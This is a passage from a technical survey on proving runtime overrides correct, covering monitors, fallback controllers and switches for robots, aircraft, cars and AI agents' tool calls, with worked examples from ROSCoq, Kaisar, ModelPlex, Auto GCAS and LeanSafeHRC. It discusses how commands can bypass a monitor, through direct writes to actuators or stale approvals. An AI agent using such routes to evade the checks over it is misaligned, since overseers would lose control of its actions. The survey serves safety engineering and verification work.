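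The problem arises only with numbers that a program can only approximate. A computer can compare two fractions exactly. If the sensor readings and constants are fractions, the controller can decide the acceleration test for the robot with inertia without any tolerance, because the formula uses only addition, multiplication and division. The problem appears when the controller computes with angles or solutions of differential equations, or when the theorem refers to the true distance instead of the reading.

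### ROSCoq

Anand and Knepper applied constructive real numbers to a physical robot in *ROSCoq* (2015), a framework for writing robot programs in Coq and proving them correct. They use the exact reals of the CoRN library instead of floating-point numbers, so they do not have to track a rounding error at every operation in their proofs about a calculation. In their main example, an iRobot Create, a small wheeled robot, receives the coordinates of a target, turns on the spot until it faces the target, and then drives straight ahead.

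The program converts the coordinates into an angle and a distance, both exact real numbers, and divides them by the turning speed and the driving speed to find how long each movement should last. It must also choose whether to turn left or right. This depends on the sign of the angle, which a program cannot determine for an arbitrary exact real. The program instead checks the sign of y, which it can determine because the coordinates in the request are fractions. If the robot starts at the origin and faces along the x-axis, the target lies to its left exactly when y is positive.

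The theorem bounds how far the robot can be from the target when it stops. The model allows for several sources of error: the motors take time to react and do not exactly reach the commanded speed, messages arrive with some delay, and the program has to round its exact durations before it can act on them. Errors during the drive leave the robot short of the target or beyond it. An error in the turn matters more the farther the robot drives. If the target is 1.41 metres away, a robot that points 2 degrees off ends up about 5 cm to one side.

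The place where a robot stops can indicate which kind of error was larger. If the target is (−1, 1) and the robot stops at (−1.06, 0.94), in metres, it is about 8.5 cm from the target. Nearly all of that is an error of direction, because the robot's distance from the start is correct to within 3 mm, while its bearing is off by about 3.4 degrees. Test runs cannot confirm a bound that covers every possible run, but they can help show whether the assumed error limits are realistic. The proof also does not cover the machine code, as Bohrer and colleagues point out when they compare ROSCoq with VeriPhy.

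### Games against the environment

ROSCoq's robot carries out a fixed plan, but a controller that runs in a loop has to respond to an environment it does not control. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) models this as a game between two players. Angel makes the controller's choices, and Demon makes the choices the controller cannot influence, such as when the next cycle begins.

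Constructive Differential Game Logic (CdGL) extends the programs of differential dynamic logic with an operator that passes control between two players, Angel and Demon. The player in control may choose a branch, pick a number, decide how long the system follows a differential equation, or decide whether to repeat a loop. A player who cannot satisfy a test loses immediately. The formula [α]G means that Angel has a strategy that makes G true at the end of α when Demon starts in control. If Angel never has a choice, the formula has its earlier meaning, that G holds after every run of α.

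*Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) gives an example in which a cart stands on a track with Demon on its left and Angel on its right. In each round Demon sets a force L to 1 or −1, then Angel sets a force R to 1 or −1, and the cart moves at speed L + R for as long as Demon likes. Angel can keep the cart in place by always playing R = −L, and the proof that Angel wins contains this rule. Replacing Angel's choice with the rule turns the game into an ordinary system in which only Demon chooses. Bohrer and Platzer prove that this construction works for every CdGL proof, so tools for ordinary systems, such as KeYmaera X's monitor generator, can in principle be used on games.

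In CdGL, every proof that a player wins corresponds to a strategy that a computer can carry out, whereas a proof in an older classical version of the logic shows only that a winning strategy exists. If a CdGL proof establishes "A or B", then in any particular state it yields a proof of A or a proof of B. For example, every real x satisfies "x < 1 or x > 0". Neither half is true of every x, but a strategy can always find a half that is true of the current x.

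Only Angel, the player with the strategy, has to compute anything. Angel must respond to any real number Demon picks, including ones no program can compute. Bohrer and Platzer remark that the opponent of a physical control system is rarely a computer. They proved the soundness of CdGL on paper. A major reason they did not use a proof assistant is that Coq and similar systems reject a kind of definition the proof needs.

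### Reaching a goal without passing it

The main example in *Constructive Hybrid Games* is a car that starts at rest at position 0 and must stop at position g without passing it. In each cycle, Angel chooses an acceleration between −B and A, and Demon lets time run for at least T/2 and at most T seconds. Without the lower limit, Demon could make each cycle much shorter than the one before, so that the car never reached g. Demon has to meet the lower limit only after Angel has shown that the car has not passed g, so the car must be safe at every moment of the cycle.

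To simplify the arithmetic, the strategy speeds up and brakes at the same rate, C = min(A, B). The car can then accelerate until it is halfway to the goal and brake for the second half. Since it can change its acceleration only once per cycle, it must react before it reaches the midpoint. The last point at which it can safely begin another full cycle of acceleration is

x = (g − 2T√(Cg) + CT²)/2

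With A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s and g = 50 m, this point is at 20.25 m, where the car is moving at 9 m/s. After another half second of acceleration, it is at 25 m, moving at 10 m/s, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. Beyond that point, the strategy is to predict where the car will be at the end of each cycle and choose its acceleration accordingly. To prove that the car arrives, Bohrer and Platzer also keep its speed above a lower limit that depends on its position, so that it covers at least a fixed distance in every cycle.

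The car stops at exactly x = g, even though no program can decide in general whether two exact reals are equal. The proof uses minimum and maximum instead of yes-or-no comparisons. A program can compute the minimum of two real numbers without finding out which is smaller. If two fractions approximate the numbers to within some error, the smaller fraction approximates the minimum to within the same error.

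The corridor robot could use the same technique. If it sets its speed to min(V, d/ε), it never exceeds its top speed V, and it covers at most the distance d before its next decision, so d ≥ 0 stays true. It drives at 25 cm/s when it is 5.5 cm or more from the wall and at 10 cm/s when it is 2.2 cm away. The program never has to decide whether to drive or brake. When a strategy does need a yes-or-no comparison, Bohrer and Platzer suggest a weaker theorem, for example that the car stops between g − ε and g.

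The theorem as printed has a trivial solution in which the car never moves, although they chose this combination of reaching a goal and avoiding a danger because they consider it immune to such solutions. The model does not allow negative speeds, so if Angel commands the car to brake while it is at rest, Demon cannot let any time pass. Demon therefore fails to provide the minimum of T/2 seconds, and Angel wins with the car still at position 0. The formula also omits the assumption that the goal is not behind the car. The strategy in the published proof does drive to the goal, and one could repair the theorem by letting time pass while a braked car stands still.

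Constructive logic does not prevent this kind of mistake. The trivial win is a computable strategy, and a program extracted from it would hold the brake forever. Anyone who extracts a controller from a proof therefore has to check the strategy as well as the theorem.

### Kaisar

At first people could only write CdGL proofs by hand. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, the first language and tool for such proofs.

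A Kaisar proof looks like an annotated program. The user writes Angel's strategy, marking what Demon must guarantee with a question mark and what Angel must prove with an exclamation mark. Kaisar tries to prove each of Angel's claims automatically, and the user adds hints where it fails. Kaisar then works out which theorem the strategy proves. The user can also write a game separately and have Kaisar check that the strategy is a valid way to play it.

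In one example, an override checks the acceleration a that an untrusted controller proposes for a car that must not pass position g. The strategy accepts the proposal if the car could still stop in time after following it for a full cycle, and otherwise brakes at full power. The user writes this condition as the safety condition evaluated after T seconds of motion. Kaisar solves the equations of motion and derives the inequality that the robot with inertia must satisfy before it accelerates, with the proposed a in place of A. The condition also requires that the car is not moving backwards at the end of the cycle.

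Since the numbers are exact reals, Kaisar compares them with a tolerance δ. The strategy always accepts a proposal that satisfies the condition by δ or more, and it may accept or reject one that satisfies it by less. Any positive δ works, because the strategy brakes when it rejects a proposal, and braking is safe whether or not the proposal was safe.

In another example, a vehicle has to stop close to a goal. Its strategy sets the speed to the remaining distance divided by T. If the cycle lasts the full T seconds, the vehicle reaches the goal in that cycle. If Demon ends the cycle after T/2 seconds, the vehicle covers half the remaining distance. The loop continues while at least ε remains, and the theorem guarantees that the vehicle ends up between g − 2ε and g. One ε comes from the condition for continuing the loop and the other from the tolerance in the program's test of that condition.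 Nothing in this model can prevent time from passing, so the trivial win in the earlier theorem does not arise.

Kaisar sends the arithmetic to Mathematica, which uses classical logic. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every statement of constructive real arithmetic. Kaisar therefore first checks that a formula belongs to a class in which, according to Bohrer and Platzer, classical and constructive truth agree. In these formulas, "or" and "there exists" appear only in the assumptions.

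Bohrer and Platzer rewrote existing proofs from KeYmaera X in Kaisar and also wrote several variants in both languages. The table gives the number of lines in some of them:

| Model | KeYmaera X | Kaisar |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot | 15 | 7 |
| Corridor robot with the choice of action left to the strategy | 42 | 10 |
| Corridor robot that must also reach a goal | 28 | 15 |
| Robot on curved paths with inexact sensors and motors | 88 | 62 |
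| Vehicle that follows waypoints and speed limits | 294 | 491 |

Bohrer and Platzer warn that line counts are a crude measure of effort. The last proof became longer because Kaisar could not share one argument between several cases inside a differential equation, though they planned to add this feature. Users also have to trust Kaisar's code and Mathematica's answers. Bohrer and Platzer report testing Kaisar on the examples in their article and a few dozen other small cases.

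### How much difference constructivity makes

If the controller is a fixed program and the condition is something like d ≥ 0, a constructive proof adds very little. The condition doesn't assert that something exists or that one of several alternatives holds, so there is nothing to compute from its proof. A proof that rules out d < 0 is also a proof of d ≥ 0, in constructive as well as classical logic. A classical proof may use excluded middle, but the robot runs only the controller, not the proof. Kaisar relies on this when it sends such conditions to a classical solver.

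VeriPhy shows how much can be done with classical logic. Bohrer and colleagues chose the provers Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 over Coq because they offered libraries of mathematical analysis, an existing formalisation of differential dynamic logic, and tools that generate code together with a proof. They also considered the provers' classical foundations an advantage. They did not need to extract the fallback controller from an existence proof, because the model already contains the command that stops the robot. VeriPhy handles comparisons much as Kaisar does. It calculates with intervals of machine numbers, so the result of a comparison can be "unknown", and the software then treats the test as failed.

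The balance changes when the model leaves choices open. No algorithm can find a winning strategy for every hybrid game that has one, so a person usually has to supply the main idea and write it down in the proof. Bohrer and Platzer also see a benefit for the specification, because a game can list the actions a controller may take and leave the conditions under which each is safe to the proof. This makes the model shorter and easier to read, which matters because people have to trust it. In an ordinary model of the corridor robot, by contrast, someone has to write the test d ≥ εV into the controller before the proof begins.

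A developer can also write programs constructively but use classical mathematics to prove them correct. *Computable Analysis for Verified Exact Real* takes this approach to develop exact real arithmetic in Coq, in which programs compute with real numbers as exact data. The paper notes that a fully constructive library offers the advantage that every proof has computational content.

Lean makes a similar division. It is both a proof assistant and a programming language, and it compiles ordinary definitions into executable code. Its standard axioms include the axiom of choice, from which excluded middle follows, and the main mathematical library uses both freely. Using them in proofs does not affect the compiled program, because the compiler deletes proofs. But if a definition uses choice to produce a value that the program needs, Lean cannot compile the definition, and the author has to mark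 it as noncomputable.

Suppose someone writes "if d is at least the limit, drive, otherwise brake" in Lean. If d is a fraction, Lean compiles the definition, and the proof that the controller is safe may use excluded middle. But if d is a real number from the mathematical library, Lean can't compile the same line, because the library uses excluded middle to decide the comparison. A guard for an AI agent that checks entries in a company's database doesn't have this problem, since a program can compare finite records exactly.

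## What it means to prove an override correct

A complete override needs a monitor that checks proposed commands, a fallback controller that supplies a replacement when the monitor rejects one, and a switch that determines which command goes out. The proposed commands may be an AI agent's tool calls or a robot's motor commands. Saying that an override works may mean that the monitor catches every unsafe proposal, that the fallback is safe, or that no command can bypass the check. It may also mean that the switch acts early enough, leaves harmless proposals alone, or returns control properly. Each of these claims is a separate theorem, and an override can satisfy some and fail others.

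### Simplex and safety filters

The standard design for an override is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In its usual form, described by Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, an advanced controller normally runs the plant, and a decision module gives control to a simpler, certified controller if the plant could leave its safe region before the next check. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

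The switch must keep the plant inside the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. For the robot with inertia, whose fallback is to brake, this set is v² ≤ 2Bd. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple algorithm that predicts the state a proposal would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the algorithm passes the proposal on, and otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

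Some safety filters adjust the proposed command instead of replacing it. In each cycle, the filter finds the commands that keep the system in a control-invariant set and picks the one closest to the proposal. Suppose the corridor robot is 5 cm from a wall, its cycle lasts up to 0.22 seconds, and the untrusted controller proposes 25 cm/s. A Simplex switch would command the robot to stop, while a filter could reduce the speed to 5/0.22, or about 22.7 cm/s, the fastest the robot can go without hitting the wall before the next decision.

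Filters of this kind intervene more smoothly but usually have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that for some systems the solver may not finish in time or may find no command that satisfies all the constraints.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

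In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS has the same structure as Simplex, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now, and starts the recovery when that path comes too close to the terrain in its digital map. The fallback on the F-16 is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance than one the computer plans in flight, and pilots trusted this one because it matched their training.

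Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is strong evidence that the design works, but a proof would also have to cover dives that nobody has flown.

### Catching unsafe proposals and replacing them

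Let R be the recoverable set and s the state at the moment of a decision. A command is admissible in s if, whatever the environment does within the model's assumptions, the system stays safe until the next decision and is then in R again. Write Adm(s) for the set of admissible commands, M(s, a) for "the monitor accepts command a in state s", and f(s) for the fallback's command. The monitor catches every unsafe proposal if

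s ∈ R and M(s, a) imply a ∈ Adm(s).

A monitor that checks only for collisions in the near future fails this condition. Suppose the robot with inertia is 41 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The untrusted controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The robot will not hit anything in the next second, so the monitor accepts the command. At the next decision the robot is 39 metres from the wall but needs 40.8 metres to stop.

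The corresponding condition for the fallback is

s ∈ R implies f(s) ∈ Adm(s).

This condition has to hold in every state where the switch might call the fallback. Auto GCAS's pull-up would fail it if R included all flight conditions, so the system's requirements forbid an automatic recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its angle of attack is too high. This excludes the states where the manoeuvre might do harm, but leaves the aircraft without automatic protection in them. The system must also alert the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery.

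These two conditions imply, by induction, that a system starting in R stays safe, provided that every command comes from the switch and each decision arrives on time.

### The corridor robot's monitor

Bohrer and colleagues use ModelPlex, a feature of KeYmaera X, to derive the monitor from the verified model, rather than writing it by hand and then proving that it accepts only admissible commands. In the corridor robot's model, the controller may stop or, if d ≥ εV, drive at up to V. The timer t resets after either choice.

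Let d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ be the values after the untrusted controller has made its decision. The decision is permitted if the model's controller, ctrl, could have produced the same values from the same starting state:

⟨ctrl⟩(d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v and t⁺ = t and t ≤ ε)

The angle brackets mean that at least one run of ctrl ends in a state where the formula holds, whereas [ctrl] would refer to all runs. The condition t ≤ ε is there because the plant's equations apply only within that time limit. ModelPlex removes the program from the formula one construct at a time:

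- The reset t := 0 turns the conditions on time into t⁺ = 0 and 0 ≤ ε.
- The choice between driving and stopping becomes an "or", because one suitable run is enough.
- In the driving case, the test adds d ≥ εV. The free choice of speed becomes "there is a v between 0 and V with v⁺ = v", which simplifies to 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V.
- In the stopping case, v⁺ = 0.
- Neither case changes the distance, so d⁺ = d.

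What remains is arithmetic that the robot can check in every cycle:

((d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d

The full monitor also checks that ε and V are not negative. The condition d⁺ = d prevents the untrusted controller from passing the check by altering the measured distance.

KeYmaera X proves that the monitor formula implies the original formula containing ctrl, so the model permits any decision that passes the check. The model's safety proof covers every permitted decision, so every accepted command is admissible. The code that performs the derivation lies outside KeYmaera X's trusted core, because the prover checks the result.

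Bohrer and colleagues prove that the fallback's output passes the monitor whenever the invariant holds. For this robot the proof is short, since the fallback sets v⁺ = 0 and t⁺ = 0 and leaves the distance unchanged. From these results they prove that the whole loop, including the untrusted controller, the monitor and the fallback, is safe as long as the plant behaves as the model allows.

The model of the control loop allows the fallback to act at any time, even when the proposed action would have passed the check. This makes the proof easier, because the software may then use the fallback whenever its arithmetic is too imprecise to determine whether the action passes.

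### Commands that bypass the check

The monitor protects the plant only from commands that it sees. For every command c that reaches the actuators in a state s, the system must therefore satisfy

M(s, c) or c = f(s).

A maintenance program that writes directly to the motor driver would break this condition, and so would an approval that stays valid for too long. Suppose the corridor robot is 6 cm from a wall when the monitor approves a speed of 25 cm/s. One cycle later it is half a centimetre from the wall, and if the motor driver still accepts the old approval, the robot drives into the wall.

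*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) deals with both problems by requiring a token for every action. The gate issues a token only when it allows an action, and the token must match that action, come from the same time step and not have expired. A program checks this rule in every reachable state of a small finite model. The program must also find a violation in deliberately broken versions of the model, which guards against a check that passes only because it tests nothing. The result does not extend to larger models.

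It is usually harder to show that the real system has no route to the actuators that bypasses the override. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its theorems about which actions a software agent may take, but it assumes that the operating system hooks in the deployed system intercept every action. Bohrer and colleagues similarly assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory and that the driver code sends the motors the command it receives.

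### Switching in time

When the monitor accepts a command, it assumes that the next decision will come soon enough. If the command was checked against a reading taken at time t, and the next command takes effect at time t′, the system must guarantee that t′ − t ≤ ε. For the corridor robot, ε is 0.22 seconds. If the robot is 6 cm from a wall and driving toward it at 25 cm/s, and the next decision takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the robot hits the wall even though the monitor's formula was correct. To make delays more predictable, Bohrer and colleagues' software reclaims unused memory after every cycle instead of pausing to do so at irregular times.

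*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, includes the time between decisions in its definition of an override. Its decision module runs once every Δ seconds. The switching rule uses the set of all states that the plant could reach within a given time under any controller, so it does not depend on how the untrusted controller behaves. In the test that Phan and colleagues describe, every state the system can reach before the next decision must be safe, and every state it can be in at that decision must be recoverable.

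Jäger and colleagues found that predicting a robot's state one control period ahead, in their case 50 milliseconds, can keep it safe in simulation but not in reality. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while they injected faults into the untrusted controller. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, it never strayed more than 0.982 metres. With the same rule, the real robot strayed by up to 11.44 metres. When they predicted 15 periods ahead, the largest deviation was below 0.69 metres.

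The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and the motors' response time, so the switch probably came too late for the real robot to recover. The longer prediction fixed this in the tests, but Jäger and colleagues chose its length by experiment and did not prove that it is long enough. They also did not prove a bound on computing time. In their measurements over 81,749 cycles, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well within the control period, and they recommend a formal analysis of the worst case.

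### Intervening without need

A monitor that rejects everything never lets an unsafe proposal through. To exclude it, one needs the converse of the condition for catching unsafe proposals:

s ∈ R and a ∈ Adm(s) imply M(s, a).

The corridor robot fails this condition in a way that would matter in practice. When it is less than 5.5 cm from an obstacle, the monitor accepts only a stop command. Backing away would be safe, but the model does not include negative speeds, so the monitor rejects it, and in the model a robot that has come this close never moves again.

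Unnecessary interventions can also make a system less safe, because people switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to disable Auto GCAS. A 1995 study therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own. They flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated its timing. The engineers defined the time available as how long a recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. They counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

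Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be simple enough to verify, avoid needless interventions and prevent collisions all at once. For example, laser sensors detect snowflakes as well as cars. A simple monitor may brake for snow on an empty road, or it may use a crude filter that removes a motorcycle along with the snow. A monitor that can tell snow from a motorcycle is probably too complex to verify.

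In one proposed design, the main controller handles the difficult task of selecting sensor readings that show the road is clear. The sensors sign their readings so that the controller cannot invent them, and the monitor only has to check that the selected readings cover the path densely enough. The sensors themselves must still be trusted.

### LeanSafeHRC

Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, proves theorems about both policy compliance and needless intervention for a monitor that protects people who work beside a robot. The monitor is a Lean program, and the proofs are about the same definitions that run. It first assigns one of four risk levels. The distance between person and robot determines whether the level starts as safe, warning or danger. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force raises it to at least danger, and an emergency signal always makes it emergency. A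 policy then specifies which of four actions the monitor may take:

| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warning | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Danger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Emergency | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The monitor always picks the mildest action that the policy allows. Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every configuration c and every state s:

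- **Soundness.** The policy allows the chosen action at the risk level that the monitor has assigned.
- **No unsafe continuation.** If the monitor lets the robot continue, it has assigned the level "safe".
- **Minimal intervention.** No action that the policy allows at that level is milder than the chosen one.

In these theorems, "safe" is a label that the monitor assigns. All three would still hold if the program labelled every state safe and always let the robot continue. Other results in the development do constrain the labels. Rashid proves that additional violations never lower the risk level, and that the monitor gives the expected label and action in seven example situations, such as a person standing too close or a robot pressing too hard.

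The theorems do not cover how the robot obtains its measurements or whether the thresholds are appropriate. The configuration contains one distance for warnings and another for protective stops. Rashid writes that these "are intended to satisfy" stopDistance < warningDistance, but the definition does not enforce this, so the theorems remain true even if an engineer swaps the two values. Requiring every configuration to include a proof of the inequality would be an easy improvement, since Lean would then reject the swapped values.

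Rashid also does not model the robot's motion, so nothing shows that slowing down at the warning distance leaves enough room to stop at the next distance. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

### Handing control back

Once the danger has passed, the override should return control to the untrusted controller. Suppose that controller always proposes accelerating. The fallback brakes for one cycle, the monitor then accepts the next proposal, and a cycle later the fallback brakes again. The robot may never hit anything, but it alternates between acceleration and hard braking many times a minute, which wears out its brakes and may keep it from finishing its task.

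A common way to prevent repeated switching is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain. One can prove that switching eventually ends by showing that, for some fixed N, no run returns control more than N times.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, prove results of this kind for self-driving cars. Their statements have the form

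A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If P holds when the program α starts and the assumption A holds throughout, then G holds throughout, α eventually ends, and Q holds at the end. Partial correctness drops the requirement that α ends, so Q must hold only if α does end.

In their Simplex design, an untrusted planner drives as long as a condition C holds, and the fallback takes over when C fails. Nothing is known about the planner, so the designer has to choose C such that the car is safe while C holds and the fallback's precondition is true at the moment C fails. For a car that follows another, the precondition is that the gap exceeds

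vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration, b is its braking rate and c is the hardest braking of the car in front. If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the gap must exceed about 40.4 metres.

The proof of partial correctness for returning control requires that the state at that moment again meets the conditions under which the planner may drive. A counter that goes up by one each time the fallback takes over prevents endless switching between the two. The fallback may return control while the counter is at most N. Once the counter exceeds N, the fallback keeps control until its own program ends, for example when the car has stopped.

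Another version uses timers. The fallback must drive for at least ε seconds before it returns control and may not return it after time T. With ε = 2 seconds and T = 60 seconds, the fallback can return control at most 30 times. The lemma for timers explicitly requires a suitable state at each return. The printed lemma for counters omits this requirement but needs it too, because limiting the number of switches does not make any particular switch safe.

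In the main example from Eberhart and colleagues, a car with two layers of fallback has to pull over and stop at a given place on the shoulder. The first fallback guarantees that it arrives without a collision, provided that the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes, a second fallback gives up the goal and only avoids collisions, assuming that nobody runs into the car from behind. In simulations with a research planner from Mazda, there were no collisions, and the car reached its goal whenever no other car braked. In some runs it also reached the goal after another car had braked, because the second fallback returned control to the first. For the complete design with all three controllers, they state only partial correctness, so that theorem does not rule out endless switching.

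### Machines that cannot stop

The fallback for a ground robot can be to brake, because a robot that stands still in a clear place can stay there. A fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to end in a pattern of motion that it can repeat safely, such as a circle in clear air. Hobbs and colleagues call the states in such a pattern a backup set. A state is recoverable if the fallback's path from it stays safe for some time T and ends in the backup set. The software can therefore test a state by simulating one finite path, although the test usually samples the path at separate moments and could miss a violation between them.

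Another possible fallback is for a small spacecraft to drift around a neighbour that is in a circular orbit. Under the standard equations for this motion, the small craft can follow an ellipse twice as long as it is wide without using its engines. If the shorter half-axis is 0.6 km, the craft always stays at least 0.6 km away, which satisfies a minimum distance of 0.5 km for as long as the model applies. However, each position on the ellipse requires one exact velocity, and any error takes the craft off it. The fallback therefore needs a control law that steers the craft back, and the proof has to include the fuel this uses.

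The component that searches for a path to the backup set does not have to be correct. The software can keep the last path that passed the safety check and follow it if the search finds no new one. Even a neural network can propose the paths, because the proof depends on the check and the stored path.

### Overrides that conflict

Two correct overrides can conflict, just as two verified modules can have no permitted command in common. Suppose one override keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground and another keeps it out of forbidden airspace. An aircraft that is low and close to the boundary may have time either to pull up or to turn, but pulling up may take it across the boundary and turning may take it into a hill. Proving the combination safe requires a set R of states that lies inside both overrides' recoverable sets, and a single fallback that keeps the aircraft in R.

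Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that keeps the overrides separate and responds to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This makes the parts easy to verify and replace, but the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while avoiding the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. Such a system can discard any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft by flying into the ground, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this integration takes much more time and money.

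Conflicts can also arise between levels of control. Phan and colleagues study a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the mission planner's fallback sends it back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the return journey uses no more energy than the outward journey. A rover that left with 100 watt-hours must turn back by the time it has used 50. The navigation component's fallback guarantees such a return, but its untrusted controller might choose a route that needs 60. The two components therefore have to switch to their fallbacks together. The proof uses the rule that if one component guarantees p, and the other guarantees q whenever p holds, then the two together guarantee q.

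Even two fallbacks for the same task can interfere with each other. In Jäger and colleagues' tests, a real robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. When it predicted ten control periods ahead, it strayed by at most 0.94 metres with either fallback controller alone, but by up to 1.11 metres when it could switch between them.

### Obeying a stop command and staying safe

Auto GCAS's requirements are, in strict order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots to trust the system. Because the pilot can do either, any proof that the software keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground would have to assume that the system is on and that the pilot does not interrupt it.

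Proving that a system always obeys stop commands does not prove that it is always safe, or vice versa. "The system always obeys stop commands" means that whenever someone has requested a stop, the next command to the actuators is "stop". "The system is always safe" means that every reachable state is safe. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air on request satisfies only the first statement, and one that keeps flying safely after a stop request satisfies only the second.

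Both statements can hold together only if stopping is admissible in every state in which the request can arrive:

s ∈ R and a stop request imply stop ∈ Adm(s).

The corridor robot meets this condition because its model always permits a speed of 0. For the drone, the designer could define "stop" as "land at the nearest clear place". The command may then be admissible everywhere, but whoever gives it has to accept that the drone will keep flying for a while. If people must be able to cut the motors at once, the safety theorem needs an exception for that case.

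LeanSafeHRC guarantees that an emergency signal always leads to an emergency stop. This proves only that the system obeys the signal. Stopping is usually the right response near a person, but a robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table is still causing harm.

A machine can keep moving after its control software stops. In Bohrer and colleagues' published pseudocode, a stop request ends the control loop without sending another command to the motors. If the robot is then half a centimetre from a wall and its last command was to drive towards it at 25 cm/s, it hits the wall 0.02 seconds later unless other code stops it. The safety theorem is still true because it covers only the states up to the end of the loop.

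## Proofs for systems with a learned controller or an AI agent

The conditions for a correct override do not depend on how the untrusted controller works. When that controller is a neural network, engineers can therefore treat it as a black box and prove that the override keeps the system safe whatever the network outputs. Alternatively, they can use the network's weights to prove that it never outputs an unsafe action.

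### Proving bounds on a network's outputs

A neural network controller computes a function N from a list of numbers, such as distances and speeds, to an output, such as an acceleration. A network verifier takes a set X of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries either to prove that N(x) meets the condition for every x in X or to find an x in X for which it does not.

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and an output y equal to the first minus the second. To prove y ≤ 1, a verifier might first bound each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 1. The verifier then splits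 the inputs at x = 1. When x ≤ 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1. When x > 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so the verifier has to rule out most of them without examining each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual contest for such tools. Seven tools finished, and each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on the network's outputs, and combines this with splitting the problem into smaller cases.

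Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) write in *Vancomycert* that Marabou, another verifier, can handle networks of up to 68 million nodes. But difficulty depends on the set of inputs a proof must cover as well as on network size. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph cannot alter its label covers a very small set of inputs, while a proof that a controller is correct must cover every state the plant can reach. Two of the control networks discussed below have only 32 and 192 hidden neurons. Direct verification is infeasible for the large pretrained models that Zheng and colleagues consider.

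### From a single decision to an unlimited run

A bound on the network's output covers only one decision, and each decision changes the state in which the network makes the next. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) call this single-decision analysis open-loop. Closed-loop tools add a model of the plant and compute the states that the system can reach after each step. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for these tools.

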